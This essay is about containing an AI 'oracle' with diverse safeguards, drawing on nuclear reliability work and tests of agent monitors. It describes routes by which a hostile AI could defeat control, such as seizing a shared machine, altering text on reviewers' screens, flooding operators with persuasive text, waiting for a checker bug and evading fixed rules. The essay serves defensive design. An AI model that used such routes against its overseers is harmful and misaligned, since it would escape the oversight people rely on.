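Greater capability helps an AI get past every safeguard, but a reviewed list and a proof checker can fail only where people made a mistake building them.

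An AI that takes over a shared machine controls all the software safeguards on it, but not physical barriers such as walls. A human reviewer keeps their own judgement, but the AI could change the text on their screen. Operators are partly vulnerable to manipulation because the AI could send them a much larger amount of persuasive text than the output limit allows.

A specification states what a safeguard is supposed to do. If it is wrong, a list can include an answer that is dangerous for the question, a checker can verify the wrong theorem, and a sandbox can permit a connection that its designers forgot to forbid. Human reviewers and operators are only partly exposed to specification errors, since they may know why the question was asked and notice that the answer doesn't fit that purpose.

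Ordinary testing often misses faults in the specification. Bishop describes an experiment with three versions of a reactor protection program, in which 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification and the rest were the programmers' own mistakes. After acceptance testing, ten of the 12 specification faults remained, compared with only eight of the other 92.

Pressure on operators, such as a deadline, can weaken every safeguard, but it weakens a proof checker only partly. Operators can skip a second checker or settle for an easier theorem, but the pressure doesn't affect whether a proof is valid.

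Pressure is the most widely shared cause in the table, ahead of capability. This doesn't make it the most dangerous, because a "yes" doesn't show how likely a failure is. A patient laboratory might face little pressure while its AI rapidly became more capable. But a developer who worried only about the AI's capability would overlook pressure.

### Mixing safeguards of different kinds

The table suggests combining safeguards whose weaknesses differ. A proof checker and a human reviewer pair well because the checker can reject a false proof that would fool any person, while the reviewer may notice that the theorem is the wrong one. Bishop makes a similar case for systems that do different jobs, since two programs written to the same wrong requirement will both implement the mistake.

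Yang found evidence for this in tests of protections for AI agents. One protection was a set of 174 fixed rules that matched patterns in the text of proposed actions, and the others were AI judges. The rules missed 13.4% of dangerous actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. The failures of pairs of judges overlapped much more.

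Yang also compared adding a fourth judge to a group of three with adding the rules instead. Summed over the four possible groups of three, the fourth judge caught 22 dangerous actions that the other three had let through, while the rules caught 86. These totals count an action as missed if a judge only referred it to a person. If referrals count as catches, the totals are 21 and 31, so the advantage of the rules depends partly on whether someone is available to handle referrals.

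Another result shows the risk of improving safeguards one at a time. Adding rules for cloud computing reduced the number of cases the rules missed by 20%, but every group of judges had already caught all of the additional cases. Developers who tested the rules alone would have seen a clear improvement, although the whole system was no safer on those tests.

None of the test actions came from an adversary that adapted to the protections. A hostile AI that knew the fixed rules could write an action that none of them matched. Even without an adversary, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a set from outside the project.

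### One safeguard that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to combine two protections without assuming that they fail independently, provided that one is simple enough that it might contain no dangerous mistakes.

Their example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. Its required failure rate was at most one in 1,000 emergencies. The backup is much simpler and doesn't depend on software, so engineers might reasonably believe, though not with certainty, that its design is perfect.

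Let p_A be the probability that the complex system fails in a randomly chosen emergency, and p_B the probability that the simple one is imperfect. The probability that both fail is then at most

p_A × p_B

If the simple system is perfect, the two systems can't fail together. If it is imperfect, in the worst case it fails whenever the complex one does. Whether the simple system contains a mistake was settled when people built it and doesn't depend on which emergency occurs. The probability of joint failure is therefore at most p_A, the probability that the complex system fails in a random emergency, multiplied by p_B, the probability that the simple system is imperfect. If p_A is 0.001 and p_B is 0.01, that is at most one in 100,000. Engineers may still be unsure about both numbers for related reasons, so Littlewood and Rushby treat that uncertainty separately.

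A hostile oracle breaks part of this argument, because it chooses when to attack. If it behaves well until it finds a bug in a proof checker, the AI reviewer working alongside the checker may fail far more often on the attacks that follow than on average. The product is then no longer a safe upper limit, but p_B still is, because the oracle can't get a false proof past a perfect checker.

This limit doesn't depend on the AI's capability or on the number of questions. If the chance that the checker contains a dangerous mistake is 1%, the chance that it ever accepts a false proof is at most 1%, whether people ask ten questions or ten million. But the risk that someone states a theorem wrongly does grow with the number of questions.

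Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" system, which is nearly free of failures, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*. This is useful for a reactor, where emergencies aren't aimed at the rare conditions in which the system fails, but it gives much less protection against an oracle that seeks out those conditions.

At least one safeguard on the answer branch should therefore stay equally effective as the AI becomes more capable, or as close to that as developers can make it. The best candidates are a reviewed list of answers and a small checker that has been proved correct. Isolation needs an equally dependable safeguard, such as a physical barrier, because a side channel bypasses the checker.

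### Separate machines and separate staff

Running the output limit, verifier and logs each on its own hardware is like dividing a plant into fire zones. The links between zones also need attention, because a shared password or an automatic update service could give an AI access to every zone.

Separating staff protects against pressure in a similar way. Developers can keep the people who read the oracle's answers away from its settings, and make sure that the people who maintain its isolation don't report to a manager whose bonus depends on those answers. Another team should write the specifications, so that if one group misunderstands something, the other is less likely to share the mistake.

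The AI models that help build the box also need to differ from one another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that similar models that write, defend and test software can all miss the same defects. It cites a study of twelve models and 224 programming problems, in which majority voting among five different models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. Using a different company's model to test a box is therefore worthwhile, but it doesn't replace human testers or a formal proof.

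### Stopping after one failure

The IAEA's 1996 guidance for nuclear plants is that having several defences doesn't justify running a plant without one of them. This is relevant to an oracle because, if one safeguard fails and the rest hold, its operators may feel reassured that the design worked and want to carry on during the repair.

With an oracle, there is a further reason to stop, because a safeguard's failure is evidence that the AI is highly capable. In the earlier example with three safeguards, one failure raises the chance that the AI is highly capable from 10% to 55%. The other two safeguards then have about a 17% chance of failing together on the next occasion, rather than the 1% expected if failures were assumed to be independent.

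Stopping can also make redundancy more effective. Bishop compares three versions of a program that decide by majority with two versions that trigger a shutdown if they disagree. Suppose each version has a 10% chance of being faulty, independently of the others, and that faulty versions always make the same mistake. The chance of being unsafe is then 2.8% for the group of three and 1% for the pair. An oracle's operators can use the safer pair because they can nearly always wait.

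The rule works only if somebody detects the failure and acts on it. OpenAI's staff received an alert in June 2026 and let the run continue. An automatic stop would take that decision away from staff, as long as the people under pressure for results couldn't restart the oracle. Developers would also have to define failure in advance, and the definition would have to include successful attacks that caused no harm.

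### Costs and causes that remain

These measures make an oracle slower, more expensive and less useful. If any of four safeguards can stop the work, and each independently raises a false alarm on 2% of questions, false alarms will stop it on about 8% of questions. A laboratory that asks 100 questions a year and spends a week investigating each alarm will lose about eight weeks. Separate teams need more staff, and people can't prove the answers to most of the questions they would like to ask.

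These drawbacks can weaken the safeguards by putting more pressure on operators. A very strict box that people abandon after a month may protect them less than a slightly looser one they keep using. Developers can reduce this risk by limiting the oracle to questions that suit its safeguards, such as whether a program meets its specification. But this rules out many of the uses that would make an oracle valuable.

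A more fundamental objection is that one organisation usually designs and pays for all the safeguards, so they can fail together even if they run on different machines and belong to different teams. A single budget cut can weaken them all, and the designers may share a false belief, such as that nobody outside could receive a certain signal.

Outside reviewers with their own funding and the power to stop the work would help, but they would probably have read the same research as the box's designers and might depend on the same few AI companies for expertise. The IAEA accepts that some failures, such as a reactor's pressure vessel suddenly breaking, leave no independent defence. In those cases it recommends extra precautions, including better materials, regular inspections and wider safety margins. The box's designers could do the same by allowing for an AI far more capable than their tests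 suggest. For example, if they estimate that the shortest dangerous message is 40 bits long, they could limit each answer to five bits and review every possible answer.
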